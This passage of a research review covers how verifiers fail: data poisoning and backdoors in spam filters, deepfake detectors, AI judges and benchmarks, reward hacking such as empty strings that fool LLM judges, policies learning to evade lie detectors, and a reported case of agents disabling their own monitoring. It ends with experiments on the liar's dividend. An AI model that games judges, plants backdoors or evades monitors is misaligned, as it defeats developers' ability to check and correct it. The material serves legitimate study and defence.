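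When the attacker poisoned the test questions and the developer trained on them, more poison generally raised the model's score on two of the three tasks. The test counted the attacker's answers as correct, so a model that had learned the backdoor was marked correct on those questions. A developer who tests a model only on the data supplier's questions could mistake a backdoor for an improvement.

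Wu and colleagues did not test whether the data would be adopted by real developers, who may care as much about a supplier's reputation as about a few extra points. The researchers ran each configuration only once, on models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The attack was much weaker when models learned from pairs of better and worse answers, with success rates of 30% and 7% on the two models tested.

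### Poisoning outside the laboratory

Spam filters are an obvious target because many of them learn from emails that strangers send. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tested attacks on SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. Their attacker could only send emails, which the filter then learned from as correctly labeled spam. Because these emails were full of ordinary words, the filter came to treat those words as signs of spam.

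About 100 of these emails in a training set of 10,000 made the filter misclassify so much genuine mail that most users would have had no reason to keep using the filter. The attack was less subtle than 1% suggests, because the emails were very long. When they made up 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as the original training set.

Nelson and colleagues also tried to block a particular message, such as a rival company's bid for a contract. An attacker who knew the message well could keep it out of the inbox 90% of the time. An attacker who could guess only 30% of its words still changed how the filter classified 60% of the target messages.

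These were laboratory experiments on stored email. Bursztein (2018), who led anti-abuse research at Google, describes attempts in the field in *Attacks against machine learning*, writing that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". There were at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

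This is good evidence that attackers try to poison a verifier that matters to them, but Bursztein does not say whether any of the attempts made the filter worse. The spammers were trying to shift the filter's judgement in general, not to plant a backdoor.

Few real-world attacks have been documented, and even fewer involve backdoors. This is only weak evidence of safety, since a working backdoor doesn't reduce accuracy on normal inputs and a company that found one might not announce it. But attackers may also rarely use backdoors, because rewording an essay or cropping a picture is much easier than corrupting a dataset and waiting for someone to train on it. A backdoor makes more sense for someone who expects to use it many times or sell it.

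### How much access does an attacker need?

One objection is that these experiments give the attacker unrealistic access to the training data. The failure of web poisoning against judges supports this, as does the deepfake study. The study's stated poisoning rate is 5%, but to make the passcode work, the attacker also added other trigger patterns to about half of the images in one class. Although those images were correctly labeled, the attacker still altered close to 30% of the collection.

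Simpler backdoors don't need the extra images. When Yuan and colleagues tried six older methods at the 5% rate, average success rates ranged from 66% to 96%, although four of the methods used visible triggers.

The objection is strongest against a study of face recognition. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki, 2025) describes an attack on tools that check whether a camera is seeing a live person or a photograph or screen. In the main results, the attacker replaced 50% to 80% of the live images in the training data, and the backdoor worked between 40% and 100% of the time. In one of the cases with 100% success, the detector's average error rate rose from 13% to 19%, which its developer might notice. Iwamatsu and colleagues call the attack a realistic threat, but anyone who can replace most of the live images already largely controls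 the dataset.

Other attacks need far less poisoned data. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* cites backdoors that succeeded with 1% of the data poisoned in recommendation systems and as little as 0.005% elsewhere. In one BenchDoor test, 100 poisoned examples in a training set of 10,000 produced a success rate of at least 99%. With 200 examples, the success rate was below 8% when the poison had to reach the model through the benchmark's test questions.

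Whether the access is realistic depends mostly on who supplies the data. A stranger would struggle to put examples and scores of their choosing into a company's private dataset. But a spammer supplies training data by sending email, and a BenchDoor attacker supplies it by publishing something useful. Tong and colleagues cite earlier work showing that people can buy expired web domains that public datasets still point to and change what later users download. A company that downloads a finished judge from a stranger gives that person the full control shown in the bottom row of the table.

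So the objection is a good reason to doubt that outsiders can easily poison a carefully built private verifier. It applies much less to verifiers built from public data, user reports or downloaded models, so rules about where data comes from are one possible defence.

### Which defences worked?

Nelson and colleagues tested a filter that measured how each new email affected accuracy and excluded harmful ones from training. It caught every email from the broad attack and wrongly rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. But it could not identify emails designed to block one particular message, because that message would arrive later and wasn't in the test.

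Bursztein recommends limiting how much any small group of users can contribute to the training data, comparing each new classifier with the previous one, and keeping a trusted set of examples that the classifier must get right before launch. These are sensible protections against mass false reports, but the comparison and the trusted set would probably miss a backdoor because neither is likely to include the trigger.

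Yuan and colleagues tried four standard defences, including further training on clean images and removing most of the neurons in one layer. Before the defences, 97% of triggered fakes passed, and afterwards between 84% and 99% still did. Compression and cropping had little effect on the trigger. Heavy blurring almost completely disabled it, but blurring also degrades the faces and might remove the subtle traces that detectors rely on.

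Judges were easier to repair. For the odd-word trigger under full control, Tong and colleagues reduced the share of top scores from 94% to 6% by training the judge further on clean data. Merging the judge with another model by averaging their weights reduced it to 0% and slightly improved the judge's ordinary accuracy. Showing the judge a few worked examples reduced it only to 75%. Merging also takes little compute, so it looks like the best option here, but these tests didn't include an attacker who had planned for merging.

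The BenchDoor results are more encouraging for defenders than they first appear. Wu and colleagues tried two filters that look for unusual training examples. The first used perplexity and caught less than 3% of the poison at a false positive rate of up to 5%. The second measured how badly a model trained on the data predicted each answer, and treated the worst predictions as the most suspicious. Its AUROC was 0.03 on one task and 0.00 on the other two, so it ranked almost all the poisoned examples as less suspicious than the clean ones. Reversing the ranking would therefore have separated the two groups almost perfectly on these tasks.

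The filter was so consistently wrong that developers would have caught nearly all the poison by reversing it and removing the examples that the model predicted best. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that reversing the filters may help. But developers would have to know which direction to use, and an attacker who expected the reversed filter might be able to design data that avoids it.

When Wu and colleagues had AI models paraphrase the poisoned questions, triggers made of rare words or invisible characters almost always disappeared. But a trigger based on the topic of the text survived in more than 99% of cases.

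Screening the data itself may also fail. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned.

Even training a model on suspicious data as a test can give false reassurance. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on 5,000 lists of numbers. Another copy of the model, told to answer only in German, had written the lists for a user named Michael. The trained model never answered in German. But when the researchers added 100,000 clean lists written for other users to the training data, the model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

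The researchers found the same pattern in a simple image classifier, which is closer to a detector. The poisoned images were handwritten digits with a white patch in the corner, mislabelled as 7. The classifier labelled new kinds of digit with the patch as 7 only 10% of the time. That rose to 61% after the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that clean data provides a contrast that isolates the trigger. If every example of a task contains the trigger, either the task or the trigger could explain the unusual behaviour. Clean examples of the same task show that it must be the trigger. Clean data isn't always necessary, since a different model learned the German backdoor from a large enough set of poisoned lists alone.

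A developer could therefore test a supplier's dataset by itself, find nothing wrong, and then create the backdoor by mixing in clean data. Testing a model trained on the final mixture would be better, but that model would also look normal without the trigger.

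## Training against reward models, judges and lie detectors

A verifier can fail during training even if nobody has poisoned it. Tong and colleagues had to corrupt an AI judge to make it give bad answers top scores, but a policy may also happen to produce answers that an uncorrupted judge overrates. Training then makes those answers more common, so scores rise without the answers getting better, which is called reward hacking.

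### How training finds a verifier's errors

The policy writes several answers to a question, the verifier scores them, and training adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. When the verifier marks answers right or wrong, for example by running code against tests, researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

A common training method, GRPO, compares each answer with the others the policy wrote for the same question. How strongly it reinforces an answer depends on the answer's advantage:

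advantage = (reward − group's average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the policy writes eight answers and each accepted answer earns 1 point. If the verifier accepts only one, that answer has an advantage of about 2.5. If it accepts seven, each of them has an advantage of about 0.35. If it accepts all eight, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question.

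The reward doesn't depend on whether an accepted answer was correct. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses how reward and correctness can move in opposite directions as a result. Suppose a verifier accepts 50% of answers and 10% of those are wrong, so that 45% of all answers are correct. If training raises acceptance to 70% but 40% of the accepted answers are now wrong, only 42% of all answers are correct.

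The problem can also reinforce itself, because wrong answers that the verifier accepts influence each training step in proportion to how common they are. As the policy produces more of them, training tends to favour them more strongly. Moya and colleagues note that this doesn't always happen, because learning to answer correctly can steer the policy away from such answers.

The earlier formula for when an attack is worthwhile still helps here, even though no human attacker is involved. Training relies almost entirely on the verifier, and another attempt takes almost no effort. Even a small run of 300 steps with 256 answers per step makes 76,800 attempts.

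### Over-optimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the classic measurements. Developers usually train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers. Having people check each policy's new answers would have been expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in their place. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised policies against the smaller models, and checked the results with the large one.

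The smaller model's score kept rising, but the large model's score, which counted as the truth in this experiment, rose at first and then fell. Researchers call this over-optimisation, an example of Goodhart's law.

Gao and colleagues found formulas for the curve. The simpler one is for best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks its favourite:

true score = d × (α − β × d)

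Here d, the square root of the KL divergence, measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the policy would normally write. The constant α reflects the real improvement from following the reward model, and β reflects how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that improvement. The true score peaks at d = α ÷ 2β.

With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, picking from about 150 answers gives the highest true score, 1. Picking from 60,000 lowers it to about 0.66, even though the reward model gives the chosen answer a higher score. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, they replaced β × d with β × log d.

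Larger reward models and more training data both raised the true score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models hardly did better than chance. A penalty for moving away from the original policy didn't improve the trade-off between the true score and distance from that policy. It worked much like stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

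They also show that random noise alone doesn't explain the fall. If the measured score is the true score plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve, then:

expected true gain = measured gain × variance of true score ÷ (variance of true score + variance of noise)

When the two variances are equal, half of the measured gain is real, so the policy still improves. The true score can fall only if the reward model makes some other kind of error, such as consistently overrating a type of bad answer.

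The large reward model surely had its own errors, so these curves show how one model's scores diverge from another's, and they may look different when measured against human judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula also fits methods that train a policy directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. The effect of the amount of preference data is less settled. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied this amount without finding an explicit law.

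### Judges that accept empty answers

An AI judge can have much cruder faults. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, July 2025) describes a training run that collapsed. The policy stopped solving problems and wrote only phrases such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept marking these answers correct, although it was given the right answer to compare them with.

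They then tried ten nearly empty answers, including a blank space and single punctuation marks, on a range of judges. The table shows the highest false positive rate any of the ten produced on one set of questions from many subjects.

| Judge | Highest share of questions on which it accepted an empty answer |
|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 29% |
| Claude 4 | 4% |
| GPT-o1 | 3% |

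Specialised judges were usually better, but not always. One called General-Verifier accepted a blank space on 67% of the problems in a mathematics test.

As a simple remedy, Zhao, Liu and colleagues kept only the first sentence of 20,000 model-written solutions, labelled these sentences as wrong, and added them to a judge's 160,000 training examples. The retrained judges accepted almost none of the ten empty answers, although the larger one still accepted a few about 5% of the time on one benchmark. The smaller one agreed with human graders about as well as the best judges in the comparison.

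Some more recent judges still have this fault. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested two models released in 2026 on 471 mathematics problems. Qwen3.6-35B accepted a lone "{" as the answer to 84.7% of them, but "Thought process:" to only 3.2%. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5%, "True" on 0.4%, and none of the other twelve strings. A developer who tested Qwen3.6 only with the phrases from 2025 would have missed its worst fault.

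### Which loophole does a policy find first?

A judge may have many faults that a policy never exploits. Training can reinforce a trick only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it, so Lyu and colleagues combine the two rates into a number they call exposure:

exposure = answers per step × share of answers that use the trick × share of those that the judge accepts

If the policy writes 256 answers per step, a trick that appears in 2% of them and fools the judge 60% of the time is rewarded about 3.1 times per step. A trick that appears in 0.5% of them and fools the judge 90% of the time is rewarded about 1.2 times. The policy should therefore exploit the first trick sooner, even though the judge is more vulnerable to the second.

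To test this, Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned a small policy to produce 14 known tricks at different rates. They measured each trick's exposure and then trained the policy against seven judges. The policy exploited a trick in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12, the first trick it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. Choosing the trick that the judge accepted most often would have correctly predicted the first exploited trick in 6 of those runs, and choosing the trick that the policy produced most often would have done so in 2.

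Lyu and colleagues also tested how well each measure separated the tricks that the policy exploited from those it didn't. Exposure had an AUROC of 0.974, only slightly higher than the 0.937 for the judge's acceptance rate alone. Exposure was much better, however, at predicting which tricks the policy would exploit first.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers also doesn't show how well it will resist exploitation. One judge graded 97.9% of the policy's normal answers correctly, compared with 93.3% for the model it was built from. On hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate judge in only one, because the more accurate judge accepted far more of the tricks.

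All 12 cases occurred on hard problems, in 21 runs where Lyu and colleagues had planted tricks, and none occurred in 12 runs on easy problems. The advantage formula explains this, because most answers in the group are correct on an easy problem, so an accepted trick earns little more than the average. On a hard problem, the trick may be the only accepted answer, and its advantage in these runs was about 2.6 times as large. The hard and easy problems also came partly from different sources, which could account for some of the difference.

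In two runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked the trick that the policy had exploited first, but a different trick took over, and exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later than before. Exposure can't predict every later change. Once one trick dominates, another that the judge accepts more often can replace it, as long as the policy still produces it occasionally.

The main limitation is that the policy had only 1.5 billion parameters and almost never produced these tricks naturally. They appeared in 19 of 174,760 answers before fine-tuning, and three runs without planted tricks showed no exploitation. In most of the other runs, planted tricks made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. Lyu and colleagues reduced this share to 3–3.8% in six further runs, and exposure still predicted the first trick in all six. But a larger model might invent tricks that nobody thought to measure.

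### Comparing measured reward with true quality

Researchers usually can't measure reward hacking exactly, because if they had a perfect measure of quality they would train on it. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a task with an exact solution. A program uses a list of rules to allow or block a request, and the policy has to explain the decision by naming the features of the request that caused it. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a computer can work out exactly which features matter and score each explanation from 0 to 1.

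They trained a 4-billion-parameter model against this exact score and against flawed versions of it. One flawed verifier checked only whether the named features were enough to determine the decision. Naming every feature always passes that check, and the policy moved towards doing so. Late in training, one explanation named eight features when three would have been right. On 96 test cases, the flawed verifier gave the policy an average score of 0.940, while the policy's true quality had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667.

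Other flaws had different effects. The table shows the last reward measured in training, which is what a developer would normally see, and the true quality on the 96 test cases. Where an entry has two numbers, they come from two separate runs.

| Verifier used in training | Measured reward | True quality (0.73 before training) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0.93, 0.89 | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Accepts any sufficient list of features | 1.00, 0.99 | 0.67, 0.64 |
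| Checks only the allow/block decision | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Random errors on 5% of features | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Random errors on 15% of features | 0.52, 0.35 | 0.68, 0.65 |
| Random errors on 30% of features | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| AI judge | 1.00 | 0.87 |

Random errors at a rate of 15% per feature did about as much damage as the over-generous verifier. Each request has ten features, so about 80% of explanations contained at least one error. But the noisy verifier reported a low reward, which would warn a developer that something was wrong, while the over-generous verifier reported almost perfect results.

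The verifier that checked only the decision failed in another way. The policy nearly always got the decision right, so in 137 of the 150 training steps all of its answers earned the same reward, the advantages were zero, and it learned nothing.

The AI judge, a Claude Haiku model, did no measurable harm. Its scores were often too high, but it usually ranked better explanations above worse ones, and GRPO-style training depends mostly on the ranking. This was a single run with one judge, so it shows that training against an AI judge can go well, but not how often.

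Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software and a second model. The over-generous verifier reduced true quality relative to exact training in all ten runs, clearly in seven. But the loss was between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with an average of 0.22 in the original runs, and none of the explanations they tested accounted for the difference. The effect therefore seems fairly reliable in direction but not in size.

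### Scoring answers with a rubric

Answers to most questions people ask chatbots can't be scored exactly. Developers can instead write a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain, and have an AI judge check each item. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, on medical and science questions. Three leading models from different companies checked the results.

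As training went on, the policy earned credit for rubric items it had previously failed. Mahmoud and colleagues counted how many of these new credits all three checking models rejected:

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | stayed between 15% and 21% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

Before training, the weak judge wrongly credited only about 10% of all the medical items it checked. That figure isn't directly comparable with those in the table, but anyone who relied on it would have badly underestimated what happened later. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the policy trained with the weak judge improved for 200 steps and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

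Most of the judges' errors were ordinary. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a requirement, implied something it should have stated, or was merely on the right topic. The strong and weak judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but the weak judge made about seven times as many.

Even the strong judge couldn't make up for gaps in the rubric. The checking models preferred the trained policy's answers when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's when they judged overall quality without it. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but less accurate, concise and relevant. A rubric that mostly rewards including content can encourage long answers with many claims, some of them false. The checking models may share some biases, such as a bias toward certain styles, so human graders might have found a smaller or larger decline in quality.

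### Can a developer see it happening?

Moya and colleagues prove that a developer cannot tell from the training record alone whether a verifier is accepting wrong answers. Suppose every accepted answer is correct in one world, and some are wrong in another. If the verifier gives the same verdicts in both, the questions, answers, rewards and changes to the policy will follow the same pattern. More data from the same verifier therefore won't help the developer distinguish the two. Someone has to check whether at least some of the answers are actually correct.

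The proof rules out a guarantee, but developers may still find useful warning signs. Mahmoud and colleagues compared how likely the policy was to write certain answers when it was shown the rubric and when it wasn't. The difference closely tracked the checking models' scores. With the weak judge, it stopped improving partway through training, while the judge's reward kept rising to the end or close to it. A developer could use this measure to decide when to stop training. But it depends on the policy understanding the rubric and on the rubric describing a good answer, so it might not reveal that a rubric is incomplete.

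### How much verifier error can training tolerate?

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) argues that a verifier can be fairly inaccurate and still be good enough for training. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write short programs and randomly reversed some of the test results. With up to 20% of the results reversed, the model finished within 1 percentage point of one trained on correct results. With 30% reversed, it was about 2 points worse. The uncertainty is considerable, and the true loss at 20% could be nearly 3 points.

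In these runs, each random error reversed the verdicts on a whole group of answers, and therefore the sign of every advantage. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage becomes:

average advantage = (1 − 2p) × correct advantage

At 20% noise, the training signal is 60% as strong as it would be without noise, but it still points in the right direction. It disappears at 50% noise. In a few other runs, where the errors affected individual answers or tests instead, 10% noise did slightly more damage.

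Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, that random errors mostly slow training down. A verifier that consistently rejected correct answers in a certain format did little lasting harm, because the policy learned to avoid that format. But consistently accepting a certain kind of wrong answer was much more harmful.

In one set of experiments, the policy did decimal arithmetic and the verifier accepted any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy began its answers with it and still mostly reasoned correctly, but stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", the policy learned to write code it couldn't run and make up the output, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero.

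The verifier's initial false positive rate can be almost useless as a warning. If few answers contain "python" at first, the verifier will rarely accept a wrong one, and the rate will rise only when the policy learns to use the word. A verifier that accepts a random 20% of wrong answers starts with a higher rate, but the policy can't raise it because no kind of wrong answer is more likely to be accepted than another. In one comparison, Egashira and colleagues found that an error pattern with a lower error rate caused a collapse, while one with a higher rate only limited improvement.

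The two sides mostly agree about random errors, but it is unclear how closely real verifiers' errors resemble them. Plesner and colleagues say that their random errors don't represent a verifier's persistent blind spots, and they also tried two AI judges. Training with real tests reached a peak score of 0.900, compared with 0.871 for the larger judge and 0.704 for the smaller one. Even the smaller judge was useful, since the model had started at 0.487, but it lowered the peak score far more than modest random noise did.

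Other AI judges can be worse than that. In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) had an AI judge grade 450 attempts by AI agents to complete tasks on a simulated phone. Only 53% of the attempts it accepted were successful, compared with 99% for a verifier that combined exact checks with an AI judge for flexible text. The first judge accepted many wrong attempts, but these figures don't show which of them a policy could learn to repeat.

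*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) suggests that the effect of a verifier's error depends largely on how many questions it accepts the same wrong answer for. They trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems, with a verifier that accepted one wrong answer to each. When each wrong answer was accepted for only one problem, the average share of accepted answers that were wrong fell from about 13% to 2.5%. Training on the problems where the verifier rejected a wrong answer made the model less likely to give that answer on any problem. When the same wrong answer was accepted for all 64, the share averaged 16% at the end, even though the verifier's error rate was the same.

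That average is shaky, because five of the ten runs ended below the starting share and one ended at 56%. Whether reward hacking grew or shrank also depended on the size of the training steps. A more reliable finding is that reward hacking was worse when the verifier accepted the same wrong answer on more problems. Two repairs that removed the same number of verifier errors also led to accuracies up to 38 percentage points apart. The harm from repeatedly accepting the same wrong answer would explain why an empty answer that fools a judge on most questions is so dangerous, but nobody has shown that this mechanism dominates in large models.

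### Lie detectors as training targets

A lie detector for AI is a monitor meant to detect when a model says something false or misleading. Some detectors read the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Using a lie detector in training could make a model more honest, or it could teach the model to lie in ways the detector misses.

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested both possibilities for the research organisation FAR.AI. They created 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful and a deceptive reply, and trained a detector on 5% of them. In *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors* (2025), Cundy describes the situation they wanted to imitate. Careful reviewers can recognise lies but are expensive, so they see only the answers the detector flags. Cheap reviewers see the rest and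 tend to prefer the lies, for instance because a model that falsely reports success sounds more helpful.

A simple calculation shows when lying should pay. Suppose a policy earns 1 point for an undetected lie, loses 1 for a detected lie, and earns 0.3 for an honest answer. If the detector catches a share t of lies, then:

average reward for lying = (1 − t) × 1 + t × (−1) = 1 − 2t

This is more than 0.3 whenever t is below 0.35, so a detector that catches more than 35% of lies should make honesty the better choice. Cundy and Gleave instead used rewards of 2 for an undetected lie, −1 for a detected lie and 1 for the truth, so lying should have the higher expected reward only if the detector catches less than a third of lies.

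In practice, GRPO policies needed a much better detector. When the detector caught less than about 75% of lies, over 85% of their answers were deceptive. In one example, the policy lied 93% of the time when trained with a detector that caught 57% of lies, and 8% of the time when trained with one that caught 95%.

The simple calculation probably fails because it assumes that every lie is equally easy to catch. The detector's rate is an average over the lies in the original conversations, but the policy can learn to tell lies that get through more often. The incentive to lie therefore depends on how well the detector catches the most evasive lies the policy can find. If the detector catches one style of lying only 10% of the time, lying that way earns an average of 1.7 points in this setup, compared with 1 point for honesty. The trained policies did get past the detector very often.

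DPO gave much safer results. It trains the policy on a fixed set of answers, so the policy doesn't learn by trial and error which lies score well. With realistic detectors, fewer than 25% of the policy's answers were deceptive.

Penalizing the policy for moving away from its starting point also helped. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, a strong penalty reduced deception almost to zero, while a weak one produced around 90% undetected lies. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found that such a penalty only worked like stopping training early. The results may differ because Cundy and Gleave used Llama models whose developers had already trained them to be honest, so staying close to the start may have been most of what was needed.

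The detector was still partly useful against a policy that had learned to evade it. The policy's lies scored just low enough to pass, but many scored higher than honest answers usually do. A lower threshold would have caught them but also flagged more honest answers as lies. These results come from models with at most 8 billion parameters and from simple lies that contradicted facts in the conversation. The accuracy a detector needs could be quite different for a larger model.

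Models can also learn to evade other monitors during training. Cundy and Gleave cite an earlier experiment in which developers penalised a model whenever a monitor found plans to cheat in the model's written reasoning, and the model's reasoning changed to avoid setting off the monitor. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring while carrying out routine instructions, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*.

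Monitors that read activations may resist training better than those that read text. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (FAR.AI's deception team, 2026) gives two reasons. A model needs its internal representation of the truth to do other things well, so suppressing it tends to make the model less capable. Ordinary training also rewards what a model writes, which puts less pressure on its activations. The team reports that models adapted surprisingly little to such monitors in its recent experiments, but it still considers the research too immature to justify using them to train models.

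*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) offers some support for the first reason. It discusses earlier work in which activation-based detectors did worse than chance after reinforcement learning, with an average AUROC of 0.376 on unfamiliar kinds of material, even though the training had never targeted the detectors. In its own experiments, detectors built only from cases where the model had followed instructions scored near zero on deceptive answers, ranking almost everything backwards, as did the data filter that Wu and colleagues tested on poisoned examples.

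A detector built from a mixture of compliant and deceptive cases had a perfect AUROC of 1.000, even on a policy that had learned in training to answer falsely every time. The policy still contained information about what was true, but the first detectors had learned to interpret it in reverse. A developer who builds a detector only from well-behaved examples could therefore get confident but consistently wrong verdicts, and might not find out until the model starts to lie.

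## The liar's dividend

A politician who was recorded making a shameful remark can falsely claim that the recording is fake. Because people know that convincing fakes exist, the lie may work without fooling a verifier. The politician's gain from the lie is called the liar's dividend.

The term comes from the legal scholars Chesney and Citron (2019), in *Deep Fakes*, who wrote that "some of the most dangerous lies take the form of denials." Their argument runs roughly as follows:

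1. People know that recordings can be convincingly faked.
2. They can't easily check whether a particular recording is genuine.
3. A false claim that a genuine recording is fake is therefore more credible than it used to be.
4. Some people will use such claims to escape accountability for what they really said or did.

Chesney and Citron expected the liar's dividend to grow as efforts to protect the public taught more people about deepfakes, because people who know that video and audio can be faked are more likely to believe a false claim that real evidence is fake. They also expected partisanship to help liars, since people who already like the accused will welcome an excuse to ignore the evidence.

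The second premise is only partly true. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reviews research finding that people typically struggle to tell deepfakes from real videos. But there are other ways to check a recording than looking at it. Chesney and Citron describe a fake picture of Emma González, a survivor of the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, tearing up the US Constitution. Journalists could quickly debunk it because the original, in which she tore up a shooting target, was already circulating widely. A secret recording of a private conversation usually has no public original to compare it with.

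The third step was a forecast about how audiences would react, and it needs experiments to test it.

### What counts as a dividend

Liars denied things long before deepfakes existed. If a politician gains as much by saying "I never said that" as by saying "that video is a deepfake", the gain is hard to attribute to deepfakes. A strict test would therefore compare a claim of fakery with a plain denial as well as with silence.

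General cynicism also differs from the liar's dividend, because people can disbelieve true evidence without anyone lying to them. In *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, a study of Sudan, Mohamed (2026) uses "liar's dividend" for politicians' false denials and "perceived deepfake" for real footage that the public rejects because it conflicts with their views.

Someone may also mistake a real video for a fake, perhaps because a detector wrongly flagged it. This may damage the truth as much as a lie would, but nobody has lied. The mistake becomes part of a liar's dividend when the person in the video knows it is real but repeats the claim that it is fake.

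### The main experiments

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) summarise the largest test of the idea in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*. In 2021 and 2022 they ran five online experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. They preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plans but later changed some of the plans.

Each participant learned about a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had made an offensive comment. Some watched a video and others read a text version. Most then read a reply that the researchers had written and attributed to the politician. The rest saw no reply.

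The false replies were meant to produce the liar's dividend in two ways. One was to create uncertainty by telling people that "you can't know what's true these days with so much misinformation out there." The other was to rally supporters by blaming the politician's enemies, which Williamson illustrates in *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability* with the line "my opponents would say anything to hurt me".

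Participants then rated whether they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much a false claim of fakery raised their combined ratings. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. Political psychologists often regard 0.1 as a small effect and 0.2 as a medium one.

| Type of false claim | Compared with | Form of the scandal | Gain in support |
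|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Silence | Text | 0.17 |
| Rallying | Silence | Text | 0.21 |
| Uncertainty | Silence | Video | None detected in two experiments |
| Rallying | Silence | Video | None detected in 2021, 0.14 in 2022 |
| Uncertainty | Apology | Text | 0.10 |
| Uncertainty | Plain denial | Text | 0.06, not statistically significant |

Politicians keep more support by falsely calling a scandal fake than by staying silent, and the difference is fairly large for a single short statement. In one experiment, 44% of people who read about a scandal and saw no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a false claim of fakery.

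Schiff and colleagues found that rallying and uncertainty both worked on a wide range of people. They had expected rallying to work mainly on the politician's own party and uncertainty mainly on independents. Rallying raised support by 0.28 standard deviations in the politician's own party and by 0.17 in the opposing party.

The comparison with plain denial matters most for Chesney and Citron's argument, but its result is the weakest. Mentioning misinformation may have made a denial slightly more effective, or made no difference. This doesn't refute the argument, because plain denials may work better now that people have heard of fakes. Testing this would have required running the same experiment before deepfakes existed.

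### Why did video resist?

The idea of a liar's dividend came from worries about fake video, but false claims about video mostly failed. Only one of the four comparisons, rallying in November 2022, showed a gain. People may trust what they see more than what they read.

Less reassuring explanations are also possible. The politician in the text version said that the story was false, while the one in the video version said that somebody had made a deepfake, a bolder claim that may have been harder to believe whatever the evidence. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, add that half of the videos were somewhat familiar to participants, and people tend to believe things they have come across before.

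The one success may be followed by others as more people learn about deepfakes. Between the 2021 and 2022 experiments, the share of participants who had never heard of them fell from 22% to 8%. But the later experiment took place just after the midterm elections, when partisan feeling was high, so growing awareness may not be the reason for the success.

### Did people believe the lie?

A false denial could raise support by convincing people that the scandal never happened, or it could work without convincing them, for instance by making the politician look like a fighter. In most of the experiments, false denials didn't clearly reduce belief in the scandal compared with silence. Participants in the fifth answered a more precise question, whether the politician "really said" the words. Of those who saw no reply, 44% believed the politician had, compared with 36% after the uncertainty claim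 and 35% after the rallying claim.

The false claims didn't lower trust in the media compared with no reply, although only 23% to 33% of the people who saw no reply trusted the media.

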